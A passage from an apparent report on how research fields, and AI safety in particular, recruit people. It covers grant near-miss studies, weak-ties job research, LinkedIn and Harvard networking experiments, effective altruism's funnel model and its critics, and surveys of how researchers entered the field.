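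The near-missers who stayed published about as many papers per person as the winners, but their papers were more often highly cited. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near-missers' papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. The difference lasted through the second five years, even though the near-missers had started with less money.

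Wang and colleagues tested whether the near-missers did better only because the weaker ones had left. They removed the winners who had published the fewest hits for the most papers until both groups had shrunk by the same proportion. This was meant to favor the winners, since it assumed that those who would have left were their worst performers. The winners' record improved, but the odds that a paper would be a hit were still 17% higher for near-missers. Wang and colleagues concluded that failure probably had made people better, perhaps by teaching them something or making them work harder. They found no sign that changes of topic, university or collaborators explained the improvement.

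Even after the test removes weak winners, near-missers can look far better although nobody has improved. In a hypothetical case, 100 near-missers and 100 winners each include 40 strong researchers. Only the strong near-missers carry on, so 40 remain. Half of the winners carry on regardless of strength, leaving 20 strong and 30 weak. Removing ten weak winners leaves 40 people in each group, but only half of the remaining winners are strong, compared with all of the near-missers.

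Even at face value, the benefit to science as a whole is slight. If 80 of every 100 winners (an invented figure) and 69 of every 100 near-missers stayed active, the 69 near-missers would together produce only about 4% more hit papers than the 80 winners.

### Fourteen programmes, six funders

Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated both studies on 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and Canada. In *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, they report that 20% of applicants who narrowly won early funding got a later grant from the same funder, compared with 18% of those who narrowly missed. This gap is far smaller than the Dutch one, and on this comparison alone there is about a 9% chance that the true difference is in the opposite direction. A statistical model of all the applicants, including those far from the funding cutoff, gave firmer support for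 the effect. In that model, an average applicant's chance of applying again within five years was 36% after a win and 29% after a rejection, while winning had no reliable effect on later review scores. The Matthew effect therefore seems to be real but moderate, and to arise mostly because early winners are more likely to apply again.

The evidence that failure helps was weak. Near-missers who reapplied after five years had published better-cited work in between, but after ten years the difference was gone at every funder. One of the paper's reviewers noted that even the five-year result seemed to come from a single funder, the Austrian Science Fund. When Traag and colleagues included everyone near the funding line, whether or not they had reapplied, the two groups were cited about equally. Their explanation is that rejected scientists tend to reapply if their recent work has gone well, while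 funded scientists reapply anyway.

Recruiters can use this finding without believing that rejection is good for anyone. Applicants who narrowly missed and return two years later with new work are, on average, stronger than their old scores suggest. Programmes should worry about the applicants who were just as good but never got in touch again.

### When the best work comes

Early-career selection gates also depend on a person's early work being representative of what they will do later. In a 2016 paper in *Science*, Roberta Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their papers. For someone who writes 40 papers, the fifth is as likely to be the most cited as the 35th.

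The rule is about the order in which a scientist writes papers, not directly about age. A scientist who writes 25 of those 40 papers before turning 45 has a 62.5% chance of having written the best one by then, because that is the share of papers already written. This is encouraging for anyone who starts late and works fast. But Sinatra and colleagues also found that scientists differ in how much impact they get out of a project, and that these differences are quite stable over their careers. A long enough early record is therefore useful to a selection panel, though the panel can learn little from one early success or failure.

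### From old sciences to a young field

AI safety will have a high share of people who took irregular routes, because it had only a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 and most of its senior people must have arrived before today's courses and fellowships existed. Cannady and colleagues' figure of "nearly half" is more informative, since American science had an established route in 1988 and people still came by others. However, latecomers to science usually had to earn a degree and get hired. Their histories are good evidence against counting only people who started early, but they do little to show that a final selection gate is unnecessary.

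The people in the grant studies also had more to fall back on. Most R01 applicants already had a doctorate and a post at a university or hospital, whereas someone rejected from a first fellowship in AI safety may have to take a job in another field that month. That could make a near miss more harmful than it was in the Netherlands. But a growing field adds new selection gates every year, so a rejected applicant may be able to try again within a few weeks. We can't tell from old grant schemes which matters more. They also provide little evidence about most of the people rejected by a fellowship with a 3% acceptance rate, since few of them were near the cutoff.

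When a grant budget is fixed, persuading more applicants who narrowly missed out to reapply changes who wins but not how many win, though it may still raise the standard. In AI safety, the gain would be larger if good applicants were going unhired while jobs stayed unfilled.

A fellowship such as MATS, which pairs applicants with AI safety mentors, could run the cut-off test on itself if it kept applicants' scores, but it would have difficulty getting a large enough sample. It would need about 90 people on each side of the cut-off to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the Dutch one, a rise from 10% to 26%. With ten people on each side per round, that would take nine rounds. If the true effect were closer to the two percentage points that Traag and colleagues found, it would need about 6,000 people on each side, more than the whole field employs.

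## How acquaintances and arranged meetings change careers, 1973 to 2022

Grant competitions record everyone who applies, but many people instead get jobs because someone they know mentions an opening. In *The Strength of Weak Ties*, Granovetter (1973) argued that this person is often an acquaintance, which he called a weak tie, and that acquaintances could be more useful to a job seeker than close friends.

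### Why acquaintances hear different news

Mark Granovetter, an American sociologist, defined the strength of a tie by how much time two people spend together, how strongly they feel about each other, how much they confide, and what favours they exchange. Suppose Ana is a close friend of both Ben and Carla. She spends a lot of time with each, so Ben and Carla will probably meet, and because close friends tend to be alike, they will probably get on. Someone's close friends should therefore rarely be strangers to each other, and Granovetter simplified his argument by assuming that they never are.

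He then considered bridges, ties that provide the only route for news between two people and their circles. Ana's friendship with Ben can't be a bridge, since anything she tells Carla can reach Ben. The same is true of any close friendship, unless neither person has another close friend. So every bridge is a weak tie, though many weak ties aren't bridges.

If Ana works in a hospital laboratory, her close friends there have probably heard about the same vacancies she has. A man she met on a training course three years ago works somewhere else and has different friends. He has less reason to help her than her close friends do, but he may know about a job that none of them has heard of.

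Granovetter found some support in a study of a Michigan junior high school, where 851 pupils had each listed their eight best friends in order. The researchers picked a few pupils and traced their first and second choices, then those friends' first and second choices, and so on until no new names appeared. They repeated this with lower-ranked friends. They reached the fewest pupils through first and second choices and the most through seventh and eighth choices.

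In *Weak Ties and the Origins of Network Science*, Watts believes that Granovetter's 1973 paper, *The Strength of Weak Ties*, is the most cited paper ever published in a sociology journal. He also suspects that many people who cite it would be surprised to find only a handful of statistics in it.

### What the job changers said

Some of those statistics came from Granovetter's own survey of 282 men in Newton, a suburb of Boston. All had professional, technical or managerial jobs and had recently changed employer. Franzen and Hangartner (2006) report in *Social Networks and Labour Market Outcomes* that 56% had found their new job through a contact.

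Granovetter interviewed 100 of the men and asked how often they had been seeing the contact at the time. Of the 54 who answered, nine said at least twice a week, 15 said once a year or less, and 30 fell in between. This is thin support for such a famous theory, because a split of 15 to nine could easily be chance and the middle group combines contacts the men saw every week with contacts they saw twice a year. Granovetter's colleague Donald Light objected that most people have more acquaintances than close friends, so acquaintances would supply most job news even if each was no more useful than a close friend. Granovetter replied that close friends are keener to help, which should make up for their smaller number.

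The interviews are more persuasive. When Granovetter asked whether a friend had told them about the job, men often corrected him: "Not a friend, an acquaintance." Many of these contacts were former colleagues or old college friends, and chance meetings had often revived the connection. This gives planned happenstance a mechanism it lacked, which is that a chance meeting is more likely to lead to a job if the other person moves in different social circles.

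About 39% of the men heard about their new job directly from an employer they already knew, and another 45% heard through one go-between. Granovetter pointed out that if job news usually passed through long chains, many people would hear of each vacancy and no single contact would matter much. The few men who did hear through longer chains tended to be young and at risk of unemployment. In his 1974 book *Getting a Job*, he added that more than 80% of the contacts had also recommended the man they told, so it is hard to tell whether the news or the recommendation got him the job.

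Granovetter had chosen professionals partly because he expected them to search carefully, but he came to doubt that job news spreads mainly through searching. Later national US figures support him. In 2005 data, more than 67% of people who started a job had not looked for one in the previous three months, according to Equitable Growth's *How much does job search matter for job switching?*. About 26% of all hires already had a job and weren't looking for another. The study behind these figures, the San Francisco Fed's *Majority of Hires Never Report Looking for a Job*, counted only active steps such as contacting employers or sending out résumés, so someone who only read job adverts would have counted as not looking. Even so, a funnel that starts with applicants will miss many people until someone contacts them about a job.

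Later studies have given less support to Granovetter's other claims, that jobs found through contacts would pay better and that acquaintances would be the most useful contacts. Franzen and Hangartner analysed a 2001 survey and found that, in most of the countries it covered, close friends and relatives had led to more jobs than acquaintances had (31% against 13% in the United States). Across 15 countries, people who had found their job through a contact earned slightly less than others with similar education and experience. Researchers who compared rival offers made to the same students also found that offers through contacts were worth about 16% less. But the students were more likely to accept offers that came through acquaintances, because they saw more room to grow in those jobs. Swiss graduates who used contacts also ended up in jobs that fitted their degrees better.

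Facebook's *How strong and weak ties help you find a job* reports that, in American profile data, weak ties (acquaintances) were important collectively because people have so many, but a single strong tie (a close friend) was more valuable than a single weak one. To illustrate with invented numbers, if ten close friends each have a 3% chance of producing a job lead this year, they will produce 0.3 leads on average, while two hundred acquaintances with a 0.5% chance each will produce one.

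### The LinkedIn experiments

Profile data and surveys can't show whether the contact helped someone get the job. Close friends often live in the same town and do similar work, so one may end up at the other's employer without the friend's help. Wang and Uzzi (2022) wrote in *Science* that nobody had tested the theory causally until Karthik Rajkumar and colleagues traced more than 20 million LinkedIn members.

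LinkedIn gives members a list of "People You May Know", and had been randomly assigning members to different versions of the algorithm behind it. Some versions suggested more people who shared few connections with a member, and others suggested more people who shared many. Rajkumar's team analysed the results afterwards. The first tests, in 2015, included about four million members, nearly all of them American, who made 19 million new connections. The second, in 2019, included more than 16 million people around the world, who made about two billion new connections and started 600,000 new jobs.

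The team measured the strength of a tie in two ways. One was the number of messages two people exchanged. The other was the overlap between their networks:

tie strength = connections they share ÷ everyone else either of them is connected to

If two members have 100 connections each and share ten of them, they are connected to 188 other people in total, so the strength of their tie is 10 ÷ 188, or about 0.05. If they share 50, the strength is 50 ÷ 148, or about 0.34.

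The team counted a job move when a member joined a company where a connection was already working at least a year earlier, if the two had been connected for at least a year when the member joined. The team did not ask whether the connection had helped.

The team estimated the effect of a tie using only the differences that random assignment had caused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one version leads 1,000 members to make 200 more weak ties than another, and those members also make 0.4 more job moves. Each extra tie then produced 0.4 ÷ 200 = 0.002 job moves. The same calculation is used for a blurred cut-off in a grant competition. It works only if the versions affected members' jobs solely through the ties they made. The team checked that the versions hadn't changed job recommendations or how much members posted and messaged in general.

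When the team ignored the random assignment and compared ties directly, stronger ties were associated with more job moves, as they had been on Facebook. The experimental estimates reversed that. When the team measured ties by shared connections, the chance of a job move rose until two people had about ten connections in common, then fell. When it measured ties by messages, those with the fewest messages were the most useful and those with the most were the least useful, with little difference among the rest.

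Moderately weak ties may help most because total strangers, though they may know about different jobs, don't know what would suit someone and have no reason to recommend them. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *Which connections really help you find a job* describes the best ties as a balance between new information and enough common ground to make it useful. In Science News' *Looking for a job?*, Piercy, an outside researcher, suggests that people will vouch for somebody who knows a couple of the same people. This is plausible, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of news from that of recommendations any better than Granovetter's interviews did. Any one new connection also had well under a 1% chance of leading to a job.

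In industries that relied heavily on software, suited remote work or used more robots, new weak ties led to more job applications than new strong ties did. In industries with less software and fewer robots, strong ties led to more. This part of the study counted applications because the 2019 tests were too recent for the team to follow people into new jobs, so the ties that led to more applications may not have led to more jobs.

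The sample was very large but not typical. Finance and technology workers make up a larger share of LinkedIn's members than of the workforce as a whole, and the members who saw the suggestions were somewhat younger and looking for work more actively. Two of the five researchers worked, or had worked, for LinkedIn. Piercy also objected to experiments that change people's social networks without clearly telling them.

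Most AI safety work is done on a computer, so these results are probably a fair guide. But the field is small, and two people already in it could easily share far more than ten connections. A security engineer at a bank who has two or three acquaintances in common with someone at a safety organisation may gain more from meeting that person than another insider would. Similarly, thirty people who spend a three-month fellowship together will soon know the same people and mostly hear about the same vacancies.

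### Putting people in the same room

Granovetter suspected that maintaining weak ties might be the most important result of professional conferences. Deliberately creating new ties is harder to study because people choose which events to attend and whom to talk to. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017), Boudreau, Brady and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to rooms.

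Harvard Medical School offered up to $800,000 in small grants for new uses of medical imaging. To apply, people had to attend one of three evening events in early 2012, and 402 did. Each night the organisers split them at random among four rooms of roughly 30 to 40 people. For 45 minutes, half of each room stood beside posters describing their ideas while the others walked around, and then they swapped. Everyone later received a booklet with all the participants' posters and contact details. People in different rooms therefore had the same written information about each other as people in the same room, and missed only the conversation.

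Boudreau and colleagues then checked which pairs applied for a grant together about five weeks later. Among pairs from the same room, 0.28% did, about 75% more than the 0.16% among pairs from different rooms on the same night. Nineteen same-room pairs applied together. At the other pairs' rate, about 11 would have, so sharing a room added about eight joint applications, or one for roughly every 75 hours of people's time. The estimated increase was only about 1.7 times its standard error, a little short of the usual threshold for ruling out chance.

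The benefit was greatest for people who worked in the same clinical area, such as neurology or oncology. The percentages in the paper allow a rough count:

| | Same room | Different rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Same clinical area | 11 of about 820 pairs (1.3%) | 9 of about 2,380 pairs (0.4%) |
| Different clinical areas | 8 of about 5,880 pairs (0.14%) | 24 of about 17,590 pairs (0.14%) |

On these figures, meeting made no difference to people from different areas. A few pairs either way would change that result, but the figures don't support the popular idea that mixing people from unrelated fields produces collaborations by itself. The evening seems to have worked by introducing people who already had a reason to work together but hadn't met. Only one attendee was included in 148 of the 224 applications, so most applicants found their partners elsewhere. Pairs who had published together were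 about 12 percentage points more likely to apply together than other pairs, a far larger difference than sharing a room made.

Jacqueline Lane and colleagues (2021) followed the Harvard researchers' later publications and reached a compatible result. Meeting led two scientists to write more papers together if they shared some interests. But scientists from the same field who met cited each other less than those who hadn't met, perhaps because they were rivals.

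Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its 2012 annual meeting. Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018) found that the cancellation made people who had been due to attend less likely to write papers with one another, even though the organisers hadn't designed the meeting to match collaborators.

All of these studies are about collaboration between people who were already researchers. A joint grant application can change a career, but none of the studies shows that an arranged meeting brings someone into a new field.

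### Who has useful acquaintances

Recruiting through contacts can shut out people who don't have the right ones. Granovetter (1983), a sequel to the original paper, discusses two studies of this problem. In upstate New York, Nan Lin and colleagues found that acquaintances led men to higher-status jobs only if the acquaintances were themselves well placed. In Philadelphia, Eugene Ericksen and William Yancey found that getting a job through an acquaintance went with a higher income among well-educated people but a lower one among the poorly educated. Granovetter's explanation was that poorer people's acquaintances are often friends of their friends or relatives and so hear the same news, which means that few of these weak ties are what he called bridges.

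Men also seem to use contacts more than women do. In 1971, 17.4% of unemployed men and 12.5% of unemployed women had recently asked friends or relatives about jobs, according to American surveys cited by Ioannides and Loury (2004). By 1992 the figures were 26.6% and 20.0%. The gap is modest, but these figures leave out people who hear about jobs without asking. In *Patterns of Informal Job Matching across the Life Course*, McDonald (2005) divided Americans who had been hired without searching into three groups. The best-placed group consisted mostly of experienced men, while women with little work experience were more common in a group returning to work. McDonald and Elder (2006) found in *When Does Social Capital Matter?* that people hired without searching tend to do better than people who search through formal channels.

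Some researchers doubt that contacts cause any of these advantages. Franzen and Hangartner quote the sociologist Ted Mouw, who concluded that well-connected people may do well for other reasons, such as ability, that also win them friends. If so, hiring through contacts would harm outsiders less than it appears to. But Mouw's evidence is mainly about pay among people who found work, so it leaves out people who would have been good at a job but never heard about it.

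Formal recruitment doesn't completely solve the problem. In one branch of the Quebec government that had tried to make its hiring as formal as possible, 42.7% of the 2,553 employees studied had still found their jobs through personal contacts. An employer can spread news of openings more evenly by advertising widely, but advertising doesn't help applicants who have nobody to recommend them.

Making it easier for people to meet may help outsiders more than insiders. Marginal Revolution's *Lower travel costs boost scientific collaboration* (2018) quotes research by Christian Catalini, Christian Fons-Rosen and a co-author, who found that cheaper travel particularly benefited good scientists in places with weak local research environments. The Harvard organisers also assigned rooms without regard to who knew whom, but nearly everyone they invited already worked at Harvard or one of its hospitals.

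## AI safety's funnel, its critics and how people say they arrived, 2018 to 2026

Effective altruism's organisers have had a harder job than the Harvard ones because they try to bring in newcomers through student groups, conferences and careers advice. In a monthly update, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA, 2018) described the simple models it used to plan that work, including a funnel.

### A funnel borrowed from sales

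CEA's *The funnel model* starts from how businesses sell things. Many people are interested in a kind of product, some of them read about one version of it, some of those buy it, and some buyers come back for more. A business with a smooth checkout but no website visitors should work on attracting visitors. CEA acknowledged that it wasn't selling anything, and pointed out that community members influence one another far more than customers do, so a newcomer with a muddled idea of effective altruism may pass it on.

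The stages come from a companion model, CEA's *The Concentric Circles model*, which places people in circles according to how engaged they are. It defines engagement as a mixture of knowing the ideas, devoting resources to them and spending time with the community.

| Circle | Who is in it | What CEA offered to draw them further in |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | People who might like the ideas but haven't met them | A newsletter, local groups |
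| Followers | People who have spent a couple of hours on the ideas and find them plausible | Local groups, a giving pledge, regional conferences, articles |
| Participants | People who have spent a couple of days, or made a first commitment | EA Global (the main conference), internships |
| Contributors | People willing to make significant sacrifices | Grants, small events, individual coaching |
| Core | People who have devoted their careers or most of their resources | No direct effort |
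| Leadership | Heads of major organisations and leading thinkers | Some events of their own |

CEA's *Models of Community Building* treats the circles as a descriptive model and the funnel as a prescriptive one. The funnel looks like the circles when seen from above. In 2018 CEA was focusing on moving people from contributor to core, where it expected the largest gains.

CEA distinguished engagement from impact. Its example was Bill Gates, who has probably done more good than nearly everyone in the movement but isn't in the core because he isn't very engaged with it. Local organisers could easily overlook that distinction when they used the funnel. *Harvard EA's 2018–19 Vision*, a student group's plan, lists the funnel model among its foundational texts.

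CEA still plans this way. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 58,000 people were "exploring" effective altruism through CEA's programmes in 2025, 10,000 were actively involved and 4,900 were committing to it. About 2,700 were in the next tier, for people in high-impact jobs. Every tier had grown by 20–25% in a year.

Dividing each number by the one before doesn't give a conversion rate, because CEA counts anyone who qualifies for a later tier in the earlier ones that year. The first three numbers were therefore bound to shrink from tier to tier, whatever route people had taken. The jobs tier counts people who have such a job, according to LinkedIn, and have used a CEA programme in the previous three calendar years. About 30% of that tier's growth came from professionals who already had the job when they first came to CEA, and so entered near the bottom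 of the funnel. Li and colleagues say that CEA didn't necessarily cause the other job changes.

The 2026 overview of AI safety's talent pipelines uses the same funnel as CEA, with jobs in place of the core. It identifies where people drop out at each stage and suggests fixes. Some people watch a video about AI risk and aren't told where to learn more, so the overview suggests including a link. Newcomers find the technical language on the field's forums intimidating, and the overview has no good fix for that. Others apply to MATS with no experience, get rejected and give up, so it suggests telling people about introductory courses before they apply.

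Most of these repairs move people on to the next stage, and the overview says it is unclear how large or fixable most of the leaks are. It also says that events are partly for increasing people's "surface area for luck", an idea that doesn't fit a funnel.

### Nash's wider network

The first criticisms of the funnel concerned people outside it. David Nash, who worked for the movement's London group, argued in *Community vs network* (2019) that organisers had come to treat engagement as impact, and so put on events for people who already went to events. He kept meeting people with 10 or 20 years' experience who knew the ideas well but took no part in the community. They might want advice only once every few years, when they changed jobs or made a large donation.

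Nash guessed that about 90% of the people who knew about effective altruism were in this wider network and 10% were in the community. If the average person in each did equal good, the network would do nine times as much good as the community. If each community member did three times as much good as someone in the network, the network would still do three times as much in total.

The argument therefore depends on whether the multiple is above or below nine. One commenter thought a typical community member was at least ten times as effective, which would put the community slightly ahead. Another thought three was an odd multiple to start from, because 80,000 Hours scored the career changes it had influenced from 1 to 1,000. But those scores measured how much 80,000 Hours had changed somebody's plans, which is a poor guide to how much good the person would do. Nash replied that the percentages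 were loose guesses and that the network also contained senior officials and leading academics, but nobody had data that could settle the question.

Nash wanted more groups for people in the same profession, such as law or information security, and thought one to three new connections would help most people more than a tighter community. This is close to Granovetter's argument about acquaintances. *Ideas from network science about EA community building* makes the link explicit, and suggests that a professional group can keep students connected to the movement after university.

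Groups of this kind can also discourage people from switching causes. A commenter who would once have joined a group on global poverty or climate change thought that friends there would have made it harder to leave for a more important problem. Nash kept part of the funnel. People would still hear about the ideas and learn more in stages, but they would then go into many fields, and working for an effective altruist organisation would be only one possible outcome.

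### Agarwalla and Khandelwal's interviews

In 2021, Agarwalla and Khandelwal objected that CEA's model defines stages by what people contribute to the movement, which may differ from what they contribute to the world, and that it lets people move in only one direction. Planners who use it tend to overlook Nash's network, everyone who leaves, and what Agarwalla and Khandelwal call the "middle", meaning active members who may never reach the core. People who stay are easier to count than people who leave, so an organisation can run a funnel for years without learning why anyone left.

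Their evidence comes from about 22 long interviews in 2019 with people in effective altruism who were considering or making a career change. The interviewers contacted them again in February 2020. They tried to sort everyone's history into common stages but found it difficult because each path was so complicated, as three of the five histories they describe show.

Carla worked as a technical AI researcher but found that research didn't suit her. She felt guilty about giving up work she seemed a perfect fit for, took some time to get over it, and decided to become a therapist. Edward first came across effective altruism between 2007 and 2011, then spent several years "on autopilot". He became serious about it only in 2018, partly because applying for a conference prompted him to read more and visit a local group. He wanted to leave software engineering for AI alignment but first had to deal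 with a chronic injury. Daniel read 80,000 Hours in its early days but had little to do with the community. He trained as a nurse practitioner because the job seemed unlikely to be automated, and planned to give away half his income. In CEA's circles, Daniel would be near the core if placed by dedication but near the edge if placed by involvement with the community.

Agarwalla and Khandelwal propose replacing the funnel with a model that follows each person's relationship with the ideas through discovery, learning, exploration, a major change such as a new job, and long-term commitment. The model allows several routes, but it still looks a lot like a series of stages, and Daniel skipped one of them.

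They acknowledge that this approach takes no account of how much more some people contribute than others, is complicated enough to get in the way of decisions, and doesn't help an organisation decide whom to help first. They also grant that a funnel works well for hiring, for a group that wants more active members, and for people whose paths are alike. These are large concessions, since much of AI safety's pipeline exists for hiring. They interviewed people who were changing direction, who are more likely than most to have irregular histories, so the interviews establish that such paths exist but can't show how common they are.

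### Adding the return paths

A return path matters to a planner only if enough people take it. In the invented course that produced 60 hires from 1,000 students, 200 people entered a fellowship and 60 of them got jobs. The simple sum writes off the other 940. Assume instead that all 940 go to work in another field and that, in each year afterwards,

- 2% of those still there get an AI safety job directly,
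- 5% enter a fellowship,
- 10% are lost for good, and
- 83% stay where they are.

Returning fellows have the same 30% chance of a job as other fellows, and those who don't get one go back to the other field. Let *h* be the chance that somebody in the other field eventually gets an AI safety job. Then

h = 0.02 + 0.05 × (0.30 + 0.70h) + 0.83h

The 0.02 is the chance of a direct hire this year. The middle part covers the 5% who enter a fellowship, where 30% get jobs and 70% return to the other field with the same chance *h* as before. The last part covers people who stay put and face the same odds next year. Multiplying out gives

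h = 0.035 + 0.865h
0.135h = 0.035
h = 0.259

So about 26% of the 940, or 244 people, eventually get a job in AI safety. With the original 60, that makes about 304 hires from the same 1,000 students. About four out of five of those hires were counted as lost in the simple sum.

If the two return rates are ten times smaller, 0.2% a year get a job directly, 0.5% enter a fellowship, 10% are still lost and 89.3% stay. The same steps then give 0.1035*h* = 0.0035, so *h* is about 0.034. Only 32 of the 940 come back, and the total is about 92.

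| | Simple funnel | Low return rates | High return rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired on the first pass | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Hired later | 0 | 32 | 244 |
| Total | 60 | 92 | 304 |

All of these figures are invented, and the most important unknown is the return rate. The funnel is still a usable guide at the low rates, where it misses about a third of the hires, but at the high rates it misses most of them.

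The return rate also affects how many hires an extra fellowship place adds. In the simple funnel, 100 extra places produce 30 extra hires. With the high return rates, they produce only about 22, because some of the extra fellows would have been hired later without the fellowship. Counting everyone a fellowship places as its effect therefore overstates that effect most in a field that is easy to re-enter.

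People also return slowly. At the high rates, about 33 come back in the first year, and half of the 244 take nearly five years or less. A three-year window like the one CEA uses for its jobs tier would miss about 158 of them, unless they had used another programme in the meantime.

The model is optimistic in some ways. It assumes people are as likely to return after 15 years as after one, though by then many will have mortgages and senior posts. It also requires 304 vacancies. It is probably too pessimistic about former fellows, because it doesn't distinguish them from everyone else in the other field, though they have better contacts and more relevant skills than someone who only took a course.

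Nobody seems to have measured the return rate in AI safety. BlueDot traced its 2022 students in 2024. Tracing them again in 2028, along with the applicants it turned down, would give a first estimate.

Some people in the field think slow returns may come too late to matter. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* guessed that perhaps half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will always lag behind AI systems in research ability. The commenter would already give less priority to the early parts of the funnel. Asya Bergal, who wrote the piece and makes grants at Coefficient Giving, answered that many people go from first involvement to useful work in under a year. If only the first two years count, the high return rates in the example still give 121 hires, about twice the funnel's 60.

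### What 60% of respondents named

Data on people who entered AI safety are easier to find than data on those who didn't. In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, 60% of the 329 respondents listed a programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving was funding among the four biggest influences on their careers. 80,000 Hours uses this figure to argue that AI safety would have grown much less without deliberate recruiting. But 80,000 Hours was one of the grantees that respondents often named, and not all respondents worked on AI safety.

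The 60% is less impressive than it sounds, because each person could name four influences and only one had to be a funded programme. If funded programmes made up just 20% of all the influences listed, spread randomly, 59% of people would name at least one (1 − 0.8⁴). Programmes' true share of the influences will be higher if the same people named several.

In an earlier survey, run in 2020 when it was called Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving asked 217 people much the same question. Respondents listed 867 influences, and Open Philanthropy could match only about 38% of these to a specific person, organisation, written work or group. The rest included medical school, a supportive family and a generally altruistic outlook. A little under half of all the influences listed had a clear connection to effective altruism and related ideas.

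By one measure in Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, organisations get roughly 40% of the credit, specific people the respondents had dealt with 30%, books and other content 15%, and groups and online forums 10%. A few individuals who gave advice or made introductions had as much influence as whole organisations. The gap between the most influential efforts and the rest was smaller than the more than 100-fold difference Rose had thought possible. People had come by many routes, and no influence got more than 10% of the total on the survey's main points system.

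Few respondents in 2023 named the later stages of today's funnel. Of the 329 people, six named MATS and five named an online introductory course, while 82 named a university group and 37 named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. The survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was just starting, so the numbers would probably be different now.

### Two people's accounts

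Coefficient Giving couldn't publish the survey's written answers, so Bergal separately asked nine people how they got into the field. The AI model Claude summarised most of their stories, and Bergal added their own words about what had mattered most.

Max Nadeau decided at school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime, but he didn't know anyone was working on making it safe. At Harvard he found people who were, and one contact led him to the organisers of a small workshop in California. There he talked to Tao Lin, who offered him a job as a teaching assistant at a programming boot camp run by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He had three weeks to learn the material. He had planned to spend three days in California but stayed for six weeks. The teaching led to an internship, where he got to know Ajeya Cotra, who had offered him a job by the time he graduated. He now makes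 grants at Coefficient Giving. He called going to the workshop "extremely random" and said it had greatly sped up his career.

Ryan Kidd was doing a physics PhD in Queensland and helping to run the university's effective altruism group. His interests moved from climate activism to nuclear winter and then, after he read Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, to AI. He took an introductory course and applied to two research organisations, but both rejected him. He then joined the pilot of MATS. While he was there he sent one of the organisers a document explaining how he would improve the programme, and they invited him to help run it. He has co-led it since late 2022.

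Kidd went from a student group to a course to a fellowship to a job, so a planner could fairly count him as a success for the funnel. But he got the job by criticising the fellowship, which no stage had prepared him to do. He also lists one of his failed applications among his most important influences because it introduced him to research he still draws on, though a planner using the funnel would count that application only as a loss.

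### Reliable programmes or lucky meetings

Bergal thinks the survey and the accounts show that simple programmes "reliably influence" careers, even though one might expect careers to be too random and chaotic for anybody to influence on purpose. Krumboltz would have noticed the chance conversations in the same stories. Nadeau's workshop mattered because he happened to talk to Tao Lin. Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood, thinks he might not have his job if he hadn't talked to its chief executive in a hot tub at a student retreat.

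Both readings can be true. No one planned the conversation in the hot tub, but somebody planned the retreat and invited both of them. If each of 40 students has a 5% chance of a conversation like that, the retreat will produce two on average, so its funder can fairly reliably expect at least one even though any given student is unlikely to have one.

How programmes work still matters, because it affects what to pay for. A good online course should do about as well as a retreat if programmes mainly teach, but if they mainly arrange meetings, the guest list matters more than the curriculum. Bergal's observations suggest that meetings matter more. In Bergal's experience, events can change careers without being exceptionally good, whereas most books and videos reach few people. One reason offered is that newcomers at events can talk to professionals, ideally one to one.

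Some of the accounts don't fit the meetings explanation. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had a careers call with 80,000 Hours, which put him in touch with people working on AI safety. He already knew some of them but hadn't had the initiative to contact them. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says personal grants removed his worries about whether the work was financially responsible. A funder can supply encouragement and money deliberately, without relying on luck.

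Two small workshops from 2022 turn up in four of the nine accounts, which also supports Bergal's view. If any chance meeting would have had the same effect, the accounts should credit a wider range of events. But Bergal chose the nine accounts and says the selection was partly cherry-picked. People in the same circles also tend to attend the same workshops.

The survey also can't support the word "reliably", because it left out people who went to the same programmes and then did something else. Even when someone did enter the field, a programme may deserve credit for only part of their career. Julian Hazell, who works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, credits a grant and a fellowship with a much faster start, but would probably have got into the field eventually without them. Catherine Brewer, a colleague, guesses that having people at Oxford who already took AI safety seriously brought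 her interest forward by about six months. In the example with return paths, Hazell would be one of the extra fellows who would have come back anyway.

### Who was never asked

Coefficient Giving recruited respondents for the 2023 survey ad hoc, partly through the organisations whose influence it was measuring. Respondents who knew Coefficient Giving was running the survey may also have thought of its grantees first. Bergal acknowledges both problems and says Coefficient Giving tries to correct for them when it uses the data.

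More is known about how the 2020 sample was chosen. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected people in each field to recommend others whose careers looked especially valuable, and some of these advisers worked for organisations that the survey asked about. Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied, and each was paid $200 for what was probably about three hours' work. Since 90% responded, those who didn't can't have distorted the results much. The invitation list is a bigger problem because it left out anybody the advisers didn't know, which would include many of Nash's experienced professionals.

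Rose describes the results as mainly "success stories" that reveal very little about people who started towards this work and then turned to something else. Such a survey misses people like Carla, who left AI research to become a therapist, and the applicant who took a course only after failing to get a grantmaking job. To measure the return rate, a survey would have to start with everyone who applied to a programme in a given year, including those rejected, and follow them for a decade.

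The newest arrivals are also missing. Bergal thinks that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, and that people now more often encounter the subject directly. The high scores for university groups and effective altruism conferences are therefore a poor guide to where next year's recruits will come from.

No one surveyed the people who were right to stay away, either. One commenter on Bergal's piece had met dozens of people who seemed to feel pressure to work on AI whatever their skills or interests, and asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should switch. Someone replied that two doctors with strong public health backgrounds had moved to AI risk and were doing exceptional work. Both comments could be right about the people they describe. But if the charity worker takes an AI safety course and then returns to feeding the homeless,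 that counts as a leak in a funnel model, even if it was the better decision.

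## How AI safety organisations select and hire, 2025 to 2026

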